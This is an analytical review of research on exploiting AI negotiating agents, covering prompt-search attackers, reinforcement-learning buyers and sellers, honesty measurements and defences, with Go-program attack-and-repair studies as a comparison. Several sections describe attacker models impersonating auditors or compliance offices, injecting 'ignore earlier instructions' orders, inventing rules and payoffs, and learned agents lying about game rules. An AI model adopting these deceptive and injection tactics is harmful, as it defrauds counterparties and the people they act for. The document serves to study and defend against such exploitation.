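In bilateral trade, the limit is again 40, and every target except GPT-5.2 sold below cost on average. In the provision-point game, an attacker with a surplus above 40 has contributed less than 30, so the target has paid more than 70 for a project worth 70 to it. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in every test session and lost 30 each time. The other targets may also have lost money in some sessions, even though the attacker's average surplus was below 40, because those averages may combine unfunded projects with bad deals, as GPT-5.2's average in ultimatum bargaining seems to.

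A bidder who loses the auction pays nothing, so the harm to the target is the surplus it could have won. Against GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2, the attacker's surplus averaged more than 27, so it won the item for less than 3 on average. Any of these targets could usually have won the item by bidding 5, for a surplus of 25.

A model that is hard to exploit in one game may be easy to exploit in another. In the auction, the attacker gained more against Kimi-K2 than against any other model, but in the other three games Kimi-K2 was one of the two hardest targets.

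### What the attacker wrote

To see how the attacker earned its profits, Wang and colleagues grouped its messages by similar wording and had a language model name the groups. This produced 21 groups across the four games. Some contain ordinary bargaining, including proposals for an even split, because the attacker did not always try to cheat.

The attacker often anchored, opening with a claim to 76 of the 100 units or an offer of 20 for the processor rental and then moving in small steps. In the provision-point game, it claimed a firm contribution limit of 20 and later raised it to 40. In the auction, it suggested that both sides bid about 15 but then bid 20 itself.

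It created urgency by mentioning a rival supplier whose offer was about to expire. To find the seller's reservation price, it promised to close at once and asked for the lowest price, then asked again after a slightly higher offer.

In other messages, the attacker posed as an auditor, a test supervisor or a marketplace's compliance office, and falsely announced that high bids were invalid or that further haggling would bring a penalty. It also misstated payoffs. In ultimatum bargaining, for example, it claimed that a display error had swapped the two shares, so that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95.

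Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker relied mostly on negotiating tactics and not on jailbreaks or prompt injection, which means slipping text into a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction from its operator. Their examples do not fit this conclusion well. In each of the four games, at least one group has "prompt injection" or "instruction hijack" in its name. In 6 of the 21 groups, the sample messages tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy, and in 2 more they give orders under a false system or benchmark label. Another 4 depend on made-up rules, procedures or payoffs. The other 9 groups have messages that a human haggler might send.

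Counting groups is a crude test, because the groups differ in size and Wang and colleagues don't report how much profit each one earned. In ultimatum bargaining, the sample messages with false notices or false payoffs offered the target 5 to 12 units, while those from the two plain-bargaining groups offered 24 and 50. GPT-OSS-120B ended up with 5 units, and GPT-5.2, if the inference above is right, with about 10 when it agreed. The largest losses therefore probably came from injection and invented rules, although the samples don't show which target received each message or whether it accepted the offer.

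Many of the false notices said that the session was a test and that quick agreement would score well. This was easy to believe because the target was being tested. A deployed agent selling real rentals would have less reason to believe it, but a fake notice from the marketplace's compliance office could work just as well.

Claims may be less effective when the target can check them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), language-model traders exchanged goods while hostile agents running on the same model tried to disrupt the market. The researchers wrote six versions of the hostile agents' instructions, basing each on what had gone wrong with the one before. One early version had little effect because the honest traders trusted the public record of trades over unsupported claims. The last version cited real trades from that record, added invented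 stories about the traders' intentions, and sent large trade proposals designed to waste the honest agents' resources. It reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, far less damage than Wang and colleagues' attacker did, but these hostile agents aimed to cause harm rather than to profit from individual deals.

### Small samples and one attacker

Twenty sessions are enough to establish the largest effects, because some targets gave the same result nearly every time. The smaller effects are less certain. Wang and colleagues label their confidence intervals as intervals for the attacker's gain, but they seem to be intervals for its surplus after the search. For GPT-OSS-120B in ultimatum bargaining, the gain is 44.5, but the reported interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. For GPT-5.2, the reported interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92. Subtracting that model's starting average of 20.25 gives a gain between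 5 and 33, and the true interval would be slightly wider because the starting figure also varies.

The intervals also reflect only the variation across 20 sessions with one finished set of instructions, not how much a second search would differ. With at most 60 candidates, a new search might find a much better attack or miss the best one, so the reported figures are again closer to lower bounds.

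Using GPT-5.2 as the attacker every time makes the targets comparable, but it leaves open how a weaker or stronger attacker would do. Each winning set of instructions was tested only on the model it was developed against, so the results don't show whether an attack transfers. The private costs and values were the same in every session. A search can therefore learn that an offer of 43 works on a seller with a cost of 40, but that offer may not work on an agent that sells many products with different costs.

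The targets had only brief instructions and no software to block a bad deal. Wang and colleagues drew simple prompt rules from the worst sessions, and these rules made the same attacks much less effective. They excluded sessions in which either side's output broke the required format, which could have changed the averages if pressure made some targets write unusable replies. All six targets are older than the strongest models available in October 2026, and nobody has yet shown how those newer models would perform against this kind of search.

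### Why the targets gave way

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares language models' play in auctions, markets and public goods games with equilibrium strategies and finds that the models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. The profit-driven search shows that an opponent can exploit these departures from equilibrium to cause losses, even though the departures are not losses in themselves.

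A habit of splitting the difference may explain over-concession. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's next offer tended to fall close to the midpoint of the two latest offers. Suppose a seller opens at 75 for the processor rental and always moves to the midpoint. If the buyer offers 45, the seller drops to 60, and if the buyer offers 15, the seller drops to 45. A buyer who repeats an offer of 41 brings the price down to 58, 49.5, 45.25 and then 43.1 within ten turns. That last price is about what GPT-5.2 would have been paid per rental under attack if every session ended in a deal, although nothing shows that it was following this rule.

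The habit could also push a buyer's offers too high. When Bianchi and colleagues raised the buyer's value to about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 as the buyer offered more than the seller's asking price in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer.

The evidence for anchoring is suggestive but not conclusive. In 100 games between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the opening price and the final price. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a seller with a high cost has good reason to open high and settle high, so some correlation would appear even without bias.

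The newer figures have another problem, because Ríos and colleagues expressed each price as a position between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. If a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the two positions would still rise and fall together, because both depend on the same cost and value. They found that opening prices did cluster around round figures such as 50, whatever the cost.

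*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in simulated supply contracts, final terms followed the opening offer more closely when the buyer opened than when the seller did. Payment terms also followed it more closely than quantities did. A buyer who makes the first offer may therefore gain more from an extreme one than a seller would.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked for the cause in how agents use what they know. Two copies of the same Qwen model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms, and in some conditions its instructions also listed the other side's top priorities. The researchers scored each agent from 0, for an outcome no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

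When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's rise is more than three standard errors, but the seller's fall is less than two and may be due to chance. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities in their written reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. But when either side conceded something the other wanted, it seldom got anything in return, and the final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

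Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name something to ask for in return before each concession. Agreements did not become more efficient, and the share of failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. The study shows how loosely these agents bargain, but because they had not trained against each other, it doesn't show how much an attacker could take from them.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their reservation price early, despite instructions not to. A buyer could profit from this immediately by asking for the lowest price. These are small models, and larger ones may do this less often.

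Ordinary counterparties may not expose any of these weaknesses. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that current language models often fail to exploit the other side's reservation price even when they have access to it. A seller with these weaknesses can therefore do well in tests against other untrained agents, which probably explains the near-even splits before Wang and colleagues' search.

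Over-concession can explain why a seller gives up most of the surplus, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units when its costs were 30. Its instructions stated the cost, and it only had to subtract. An experiment by Bianchi and colleagues suggests one possible reason. They tested whether GPT-4 would accept a small share of 10 units when refusing meant getting nothing. In the classic ultimatum game, with one offer and one reply, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. When they added an earlier turn that made no difference to the final choice, it began to refuse small offers as unfair. GPT-4 seems to have recognised the classic game and applied a learned rule, which it stopped applying when the game looked different. If newer models also choose by what a situation resembles, an attacker can change their choice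 by describing the situation falsely, as the attacker did by claiming that the shares were swapped.

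## Experiments with reinforcement learning against frozen language models

Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains against frozen language models, but it is hard to tell whether the trained agents became better negotiators or only learned to beat the model they practised on.

### Lying about rock, paper and scissors

Piche and colleagues gave the most direct demonstration, using a game they designed called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims, so two players who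 both claim ten get five each. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round.

The players earn the most together if they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the one with the winning hand. Each then averages 50 points per round. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5. A player can guarantee that average against any opponent by always claiming ten, because it then gets at least five coins.

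The rules make lying profitable for one side and ruinous for the other. The possible results of a round in which a would-be liar holds the losing hand are:

| What happens | Liar's points | Other player's points |
|---|---|---|
| The liar tells the truth and claims nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Both players claim all ten coins | 5 | 50 |
| The other player believes the lie and claims nothing | 10 | 0 |

If an agent lied and its opponent always believed it, the liar would average 55 points per round, only 5 more than under honest cooperation, and the opponent would average zero.

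Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17 times as many parameters. The learner did badly at first, but after roughly 50 updates, or about 3,200 games, it began to exploit its opponent. Its reward then rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The average over three training runs showed the same pattern. Piche and colleagues plot these rewards but don't give the values. A separate match gives an idea of the possible scale of exploitation. Greedy agents from self-play averaged 50.6 points against agents trained to maximise both sides' total. The cooperative agents averaged 17.5, well below the 27.5 they could have secured by claiming everything.

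The learner mainly deceived GPT-OSS-120B by misstating the rules of rock-paper-scissors. If the learner held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the learner might say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one published conversation, its reasoning was about arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it. Prompt search found a similar tactic in ultimatum bargaining, an invented display error. In both cases, the target had all the information it needed to reject the false claim.

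A second learner, trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, followed a similar pattern. It began exploiting the model after about 150 updates and learned the same lie about the hands. The single run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees for access to GPT-5 nano. The attack was cheap, but it needed thousands of games with the target.

Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it replies. A model that reasoned for longer might notice that scissors don't beat rock, but Piche and colleagues did not test this. The game also differs from ordinary bargaining because neither side can walk away, so a player who distrusts the other can only claim more coins.

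Learning against a frozen partner seems to have encouraged lying. When Piche and colleagues trained agents in self-play, the agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway. They probably had nothing to gain by lying, because a partner that is also learning soon stops giving up coins, whatever message it receives. The frozen partner, GPT-OSS-120B, could not learn from one game to the next. The researchers also used a method called Advantage Alignment to train an agent that withstood such attacks.

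### A buyer trained on 802 products

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle with a frozen seller over the price of a consumer product. Both started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and each could send up to six messages. The products came from Amazon listings, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. Training ran for 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, about 31,000 in all.

When a deal closed, the buyer's reward was

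R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the price. If the budget exceeds the cost, R is the share of the surplus that the buyer captures. It is 1 when the price equals the seller's cost and 0 when it equals the budget. If the budget is below the cost, any deal puts the buyer over budget and R is negative, so the buyer does better to leave. Talks that end without a deal earn 0, and an offer above the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1.

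The buyer's strategy changed in four phases:

- Up to update 12, it learned to open with much lower offers. The untrained model had opened close to its budget.
- From 12 to 20, its openings were so low that sellers often walked away. Talks grew longer and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The average reward only levelled off, because a few very good deals made up for the failures.
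- From 20 to 30, the buyer raised its openings slightly and closed more deals.
- From 30 to 60, its openings fell again, but this time about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion. In one of their examples, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then said its maximum was $56 and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, then $30, saying it could go no higher, and the seller accepted. The buyer's reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79, and the seller's profit fell from $32.76 to $6.76.

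The buyer's claim that $30 was its limit was false, but how much the claim influenced the seller is unclear. The seller had named $30 in its first reply, so the buyer only had to wait for the seller to name a floor and then offer it. To separate the effect of wording from that of price, the researchers could have replayed the same offers with bland messages. They infer persuasion mainly from the course of training and from transcripts, which don't rule out that the buyer had only learned how far this seller would drop.

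On the 128 test products, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766, compared with 0.013 for the untrained model and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Training raised the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%, and the share of talks that ended in a deal from 73% to 92%. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average share of the surplus fell from about 56% to about 15%. In the processor rental, with 40 units to divide, the seller's share would fall from about 22 units to 6.

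The software blocked sales below cost, so all of this gain came from taking a larger share, which a price floor does not prevent. The experiment therefore can't show whether the buyer would have found below-cost deals, as prompt search did against several models.

### A stronger seller and hostile ones

Against the unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of its negotiations and earned a reward of 0.408, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal in 91% but earned 0.182.

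Liu and colleagues define the buyer's share of the surplus as an average over completed deals only, but they report it as 0.408 against this seller, the same as the reward. The two numbers should differ, because a quarter of the talks ended without a deal. The reported share probably counts failed talks as zero. If so, the buyer took about 54% of the surplus when it reached a deal, and the GPT-5.4 seller's average share fell from about 73% against a GPT-5.4 buyer to about 34% against the trained one.

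Liu and colleagues also changed the seller's instructions to make it beg, insult the buyer, or refuse nearly every offer. The table shows both rewards for GPT-5.4 where the main text and the appendix differ.

| Seller's manner | Untrained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 92% | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 77% | 0.380 |
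| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 73% | 0.126 or 0.227 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | 40% | −0.001 or 0.026 |

These sellers ran on the same Qwen3 model as the one in training, so the test covers a change of instructions but not a change of model. Telling the seller to be stubborn would have partly protected it. The unyielding seller kept most of the surplus in the deals it made, but it still sold to the trained buyer in 40% of talks, compared with under 1% for the untrained buyer.

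### What the reward teaches

Bergemann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-4.1. The trained models closed more deals but on worse terms, so training against a fixed opponent does not always produce a hard bargainer.

The reward probably explains part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' buyer, because Bergemann and colleagues' formula did not penalise bad deals. Training without such a penalty produces a counterparty that is easy to exploit. Differences in the models' size and starting point may also have contributed. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for bad deals and more varied opponents in training.

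The imitation stage before reinforcement learning made the models' share of the surplus vary less between cheap and expensive items, including against opponents they had not met in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value and had not memorised prices.

A trained seller can also learn whom to bargain with. In the July 2026 study of a seller facing several buyers, untrained models tended to focus on the highest bid so far and neglect buyers with larger hidden budgets. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the economic result taught the seller to open high, probe several buyers, and use its limited messages on the most promising ones. The trained seller earned more than larger untrained models and kept its advantage against buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that the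 comparison doesn't show how much a larger model would gain from the same training.

### What an average over two buyers can hide

Tabacof and Joglekar trained models of four sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, to negotiate as sellers. The contracts had seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides wanted opposite things. On others, each side had its own preferred option, so both could gain by conceding a term they cared little about in return for one they cared about more.

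The frozen training buyers ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini for 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.5 for the rest. The test buyers ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, a later OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each version of the seller played the same 1,152 negotiations, half against each test buyer. In each negotiation, it scored from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, or −0.3 if it made no deal.

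Under the standard settings, the models gained 0.001, 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078 over their untrained versions, from smallest to largest. The researchers then tripled the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the smaller models gained more, 0.037 at 2.3 billion parameters and 0.089 at 4.5 billion. They trained each version only once, and the two smallest models have a different internal design from the other two, so the effect of size is uncertain.

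The most useful result for judging exploitation came from the smallest model. At ten times the standard learning rate, it had the highest score of any version of that size:

| Version of the 2.3-billion-parameter seller | Average score | Score against Terra minus score against Sonnet 5 | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.422 | 0.051 | 93.9% |
| Standard learning rate | 0.424 | 0.079 | 90.9% |
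| Three times the standard rate | 0.460 | 0.032 | 94.8% |
| Ten times the standard rate | 0.473 | 0.175 | 87.6% |

The gain of 0.050 in the last row averages two very different results. Compared with the untrained model, the seller gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and lost 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, a loss too small to distinguish from no change. Judged by the average alone, this version would look like the best of the four.

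The seller's messages had also deteriorated. In 92% of its turns, pieces of the code for recording its formal offer leaked into the text the buyer read. More than half its turns began with "I appreciate", and some messages contained unfilled placeholders, such as one for its specialty. When talks failed, it had usually repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller had learned a refusal that worked on the OpenAI buyers it had trained with but not on Claude Sonnet 5.

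This seller resembles the agents from *Deal or No Deal?*, which learned to repeat the same demand because their frozen partner tended to give in. Testing on people exposed the problem in 2017, and testing on a second company's model exposed it here, although one buyer per company is too few to show that the company made the difference. Neither buyer was used in training, so even an unseen opponent can be too similar to the training opponents to reveal a narrow tactic.

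The larger sellers' gains were less narrow and came largely from the buyers. At the standard rate, the buyers' losses amounted to 88% of the seller's gain at 12 billion parameters and 93% at 31 billion, in scenarios where both the trained and untrained versions made a deal. At three times that rate, the losses were only 55% and 48% of the gain, because the two sides' combined outcome also improved. The trained sellers learned to name most of the contract's terms in their first message, which is a form of anchoring. Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether this caused the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most but seldom did it.

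An average can also hide a weakness on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers kept one subject, the sale of a used car, out of training, and only two of the eight trained sellers gained detectably on it. The 31-billion-parameter seller at the higher rate had the best overall score of any version, but it gained just 0.006 on cars and opened 78% of those negotiations by writing as if it were the buyer. This test had only 128 negotiations per seller, so it could easily have missed gains of about 0.03.

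### Does training for profit teach lying?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured the honesty of bargaining agents before and after training. The agents traded groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller both sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit always exceeded the seller's, so a deal was always worthwhile. In some sessions both sides knew both limits, in some only one side did, and in the rest each knew only its own.

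Another language model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and rated it on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being helpful against one's own interest. The credulity scale measures how much an agent trusts claims it cannot check.

Untrained agents were deceptive but did not profit from it. The researchers tested five models, each playing both roles. Agents that knew both sides' limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which means they usually misled the other side without stating an outright falsehood. The side that knew less took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest this happened because the informed agent conceded towards the other side's extreme opening offers.

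They then trained Qwen3-8B against a frozen copy of itself, and the informed side began to profit. A trained buyer that knew both limits lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, which would be 18 units in the processor rental. A trained seller that knew both limits raised the price by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm. With one of the two algorithms, the average price exceeded the limit stated in the frozen buyer's instructions, so that buyer lost money on average.

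The trained agents' honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that bargaining for profit and deception go together. This fits poorly with their finding that untrained agents were already dishonest and gained nothing from it. At one point they attribute the price differences between informed and uninformed agents to credulous agents yielding to deceptive ones, but in their table the credulous agents got the better price.

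Their comparison of the five models can't answer the question either. It plots each model's honesty against its average earnings in games with itself, where the two copies divide the surplus between them. Any model that usually closes its deals will therefore average close to half the surplus, however honest it is.

Honesty scores fell as profit rose during training, but the results don't show that lying produced the profit. In one pair of conversations, a model trained in both roles wrote nearly the same bland messages as the untrained one, but its price offers went past the other side's limit. The researchers attribute the harm to the offers, not the language. A judge might also give an agent a lower honesty score for calling a more extreme price fair, so some of the fall could reflect harder bargaining.

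Whether training for profit encourages lying may depend on what a lie can change. In Trust-and-Split, claims about the hands decided who should take the coins, and the learner lied about them. In the grocery game, a seller could raise the price without lying, just by asking for more.

Training also made some agents more trusting. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer's credulity score rose by 0.11 in about ten training runs. The change is small on a four-point scale, but it could matter to a trainer because an agent that has learned to profit from one frozen seller may be easier for another seller to mislead.

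### Bargaining skill or exploitation of one opponent

A counterparty trained against a fixed agent may do better because it has become a better negotiator in general or because it has learned to exploit that agent. Comparing its performance with that of its untrained version, against many kinds of agents absent from training, shows how much of the gain is general. The more the gain shrinks against these agents, the more it came from exploiting the training opponent.

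Comparing a trained buyer with its untrained version matters because some sellers are harder for both. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer earned 0.766 against its training seller and 0.408 against GPT-5.4, but the untrained buyer also did worse against GPT-5.4, earning −0.274 instead of 0.013. Training therefore raised the buyer's earnings by 0.75 against the training seller and 0.68 against GPT-5.4, so most of the gain carried over to the new seller.

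That comparison overstates how well the buyer's bargaining gains transferred, because much of the gain against GPT-5.4 came from the buyer no longer exceeding its budget. The untrained buyer had done so in 32% of its talks with GPT-5.4 and 10% of those with the training seller, losing a full point each time. If those talks had counted as ordinary failures, the gains would have been about 0.65 against the training seller and 0.36 against GPT-5.4. On this rough estimate, a little over half of the buyer's improvement in getting a good price carried over to a model it had not trained against.

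The main results for Trust-and-Split and the grocery game come from matches with the same model that the learner had trained against. They show that the frozen model was exploitable, but not whether the learner had acquired a skill. The two Trust-and-Split learners independently found the same lie against two different OpenAI models. This hints that the models share a weakness, but Piche and colleagues did not test either learner against the other's opponent.

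Testing on several unseen models is a limited control if most language models give way to a very low opening offer. A tactic that relies on this weakness will pass the test even though it might fail on people or on a program that names one price and sticks to it. Tabacof and Joglekar note that they had no scripted seller to show how much of the score a fixed offer would earn against their buyers. Some evidence suggests that the tactic is not limited to language models. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained on records of eBay negotiations did better than human buyers by opening lower and bargaining for longer.

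The distinction also matters to an owner who limits how often strangers can negotiate with an agent. The limit hinders a counterparty that needs to practice against that particular agent, but not one that has learned general tactics elsewhere.

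## Experiments in defending a fixed agent

A defence for a fixed agent is effective only if it also stops a re-optimised attacker, meaning a counterparty trained afresh against the defended agent. Rerunning the old attack is a much easier test, because the old attacker learned its tactics against the undefended agent. Most defences researchers have tried either fail against a re-optimised attacker or have not been properly tested against one.

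### Why the attacker has to train again

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that the best settings for an attack depend heavily on the agent being attacked. The researchers trained six agents, each with a different defence, and attacked all six with one learning algorithm under 432 combinations of settings. The strongest 5% of combinations for each agent, about 22, had little in common with those for the others. A tester who reuses settings tuned on a different agent may therefore run a weak attack and mistake its failure for a strong defence.

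According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the KataGo attack project's website, one attacker stops winning against the Go program KataGo if the operator changes a single setting. The researchers add that they would probably have found a different attacker if they had trained against KataGo with that setting.

The attacker also needs the right goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that rewarding an attacker for lowering the victim's score can fail outside zero-sum games. In a coin-collecting game, an attacker trained this way collected no coins, and every victim scored zero regardless of its own training. The researchers got more useful results by limiting attackers to strategies that a self-interested player might have reason to use. In bargaining, rewarding the attacker with its own surplus is enough, since a buyer who wrecks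 the talks earns nothing.

Handwritten opponents don't meet the standard either. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against sellers instructed to beg or insult, but they did not train those sellers to beat the buyer.

### Repairs to KataGo

Go has the longest record of repairs followed by new attacks. David Wu, KataGo's developer, began defending KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022. KataGo still trained by self-play, but 0.08% of its games now started from positions with a ring attack already under way. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

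The repaired KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues, who had discovered the ring attack, then trained their attacker further against a repaired version from May 2023. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later versions and tested two further defences. The table shows how their newly trained attackers performed. The last column compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the defended program.

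| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | Ring, separate attacker | 81% | 5% |
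| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | Ring, final attacker | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | Ring, final attacker | 42% | 26% |
| New network design | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

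In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of the new attackers to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then produced the ring attacker that beat the May 2024 version. They started from the attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained a year earlier. Adapting it took about 290 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's whole training. An attacker who has an old exploit can therefore update it with relatively little compute.

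### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repairs covered only attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by alternately training the program and an attacker. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the program, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the program and trained the attacker against it.

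After each repair, the program soon beat the attacker that the repair targeted in more than 95% of games with 256 visits, and it generally kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But the next attacker usually found a new version of the ring. The versions differed in details such as the size of the small group inside the ring, which makes little difference to a human defender.

The final attacker still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that started from an early, weak version and had never played against the program's intermediate stages. It won 81% of games at 512 visits.

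The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the KataGo version it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any one known attack takes little compute, and that a program might become safe if its designers could find enough different attacks to train on. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks.

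### A different network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because it uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that the program plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

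The ring attack also worked on this program. The attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training. The attacker's compute looks high in the table because the new program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional design as the cause of the weakness. They think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does.

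### What the repairs achieved

All three defences failed the test, but they made attacks harder. The separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. Before the repairs, the original ring attacker won 97% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of progress by the minimum compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. For a negotiating agent, the equivalent would be the number of practice sessions a counterparty needs before it takes more than a set amount. A repair that raised this number from 1,000 to 100,000 would help a seller whose buyers can reach its agent only as customers, even if an attacker could eventually succeed. The measured number can only overstate the protection, because someone else may find a method that needs fewer sessions.

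They also ask whether a person could avoid the program's mistakes. The defences did badly by this standard. An amateur can almost always defeat a ring attack just by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The equivalent standard for a seller's agent would be to never accept a price that an ordinary salesperson would recognise as absurd.

### Rules distilled from bad deals

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues, who used prompt search on language models, also tried to repair their six targets. They took the sessions from the most damaging attack. In three of their four games, they kept those in which the target had lost money. In the fourth, an auction, they kept those in which the attacker had earned at least 25 of a possible 30.

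The researchers gave these transcripts to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of general rules. They then put the list in front of the target's original instructions and changed nothing else. This method needs no further training and works on models whose weights the owner can't change.

In ultimatum bargaining, where a deal leaves 40 units to share, the rules raised every target's average surplus above zero:

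| Target | Target's surplus before the rules | Target's surplus with the rules | Attacker's surplus with the rules, if every session ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 | 33.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 | 35.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 | 34.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 | 38.45 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 | 35.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 | 30.70 |

The last column is an inference, since Wang and colleagues report only the target's side. A low average could also come from a few good deals mixed with frequent refusals, which score zero, but the narrow confidence intervals make this less likely. The interval for MiniMax-M2.5 extends only 0.3 on either side of the average. The interval for Qwen3-32B has zero width, so that model probably accepted a surplus of 5 in every session. The inference is less certain for GPT-OSS-120B, whose results varied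 more.

If this reading is right, the rules taught the targets to refuse deals below their costs, but the attacker still took between 77% and 96% of the surplus. Before the search, the same attacker had earned only 20 to 22 units, about half of the surplus. The rules would have recovered more than half of what each target except Kimi-K2 lost to the search, but every target would still have earned less than half of its original surplus.

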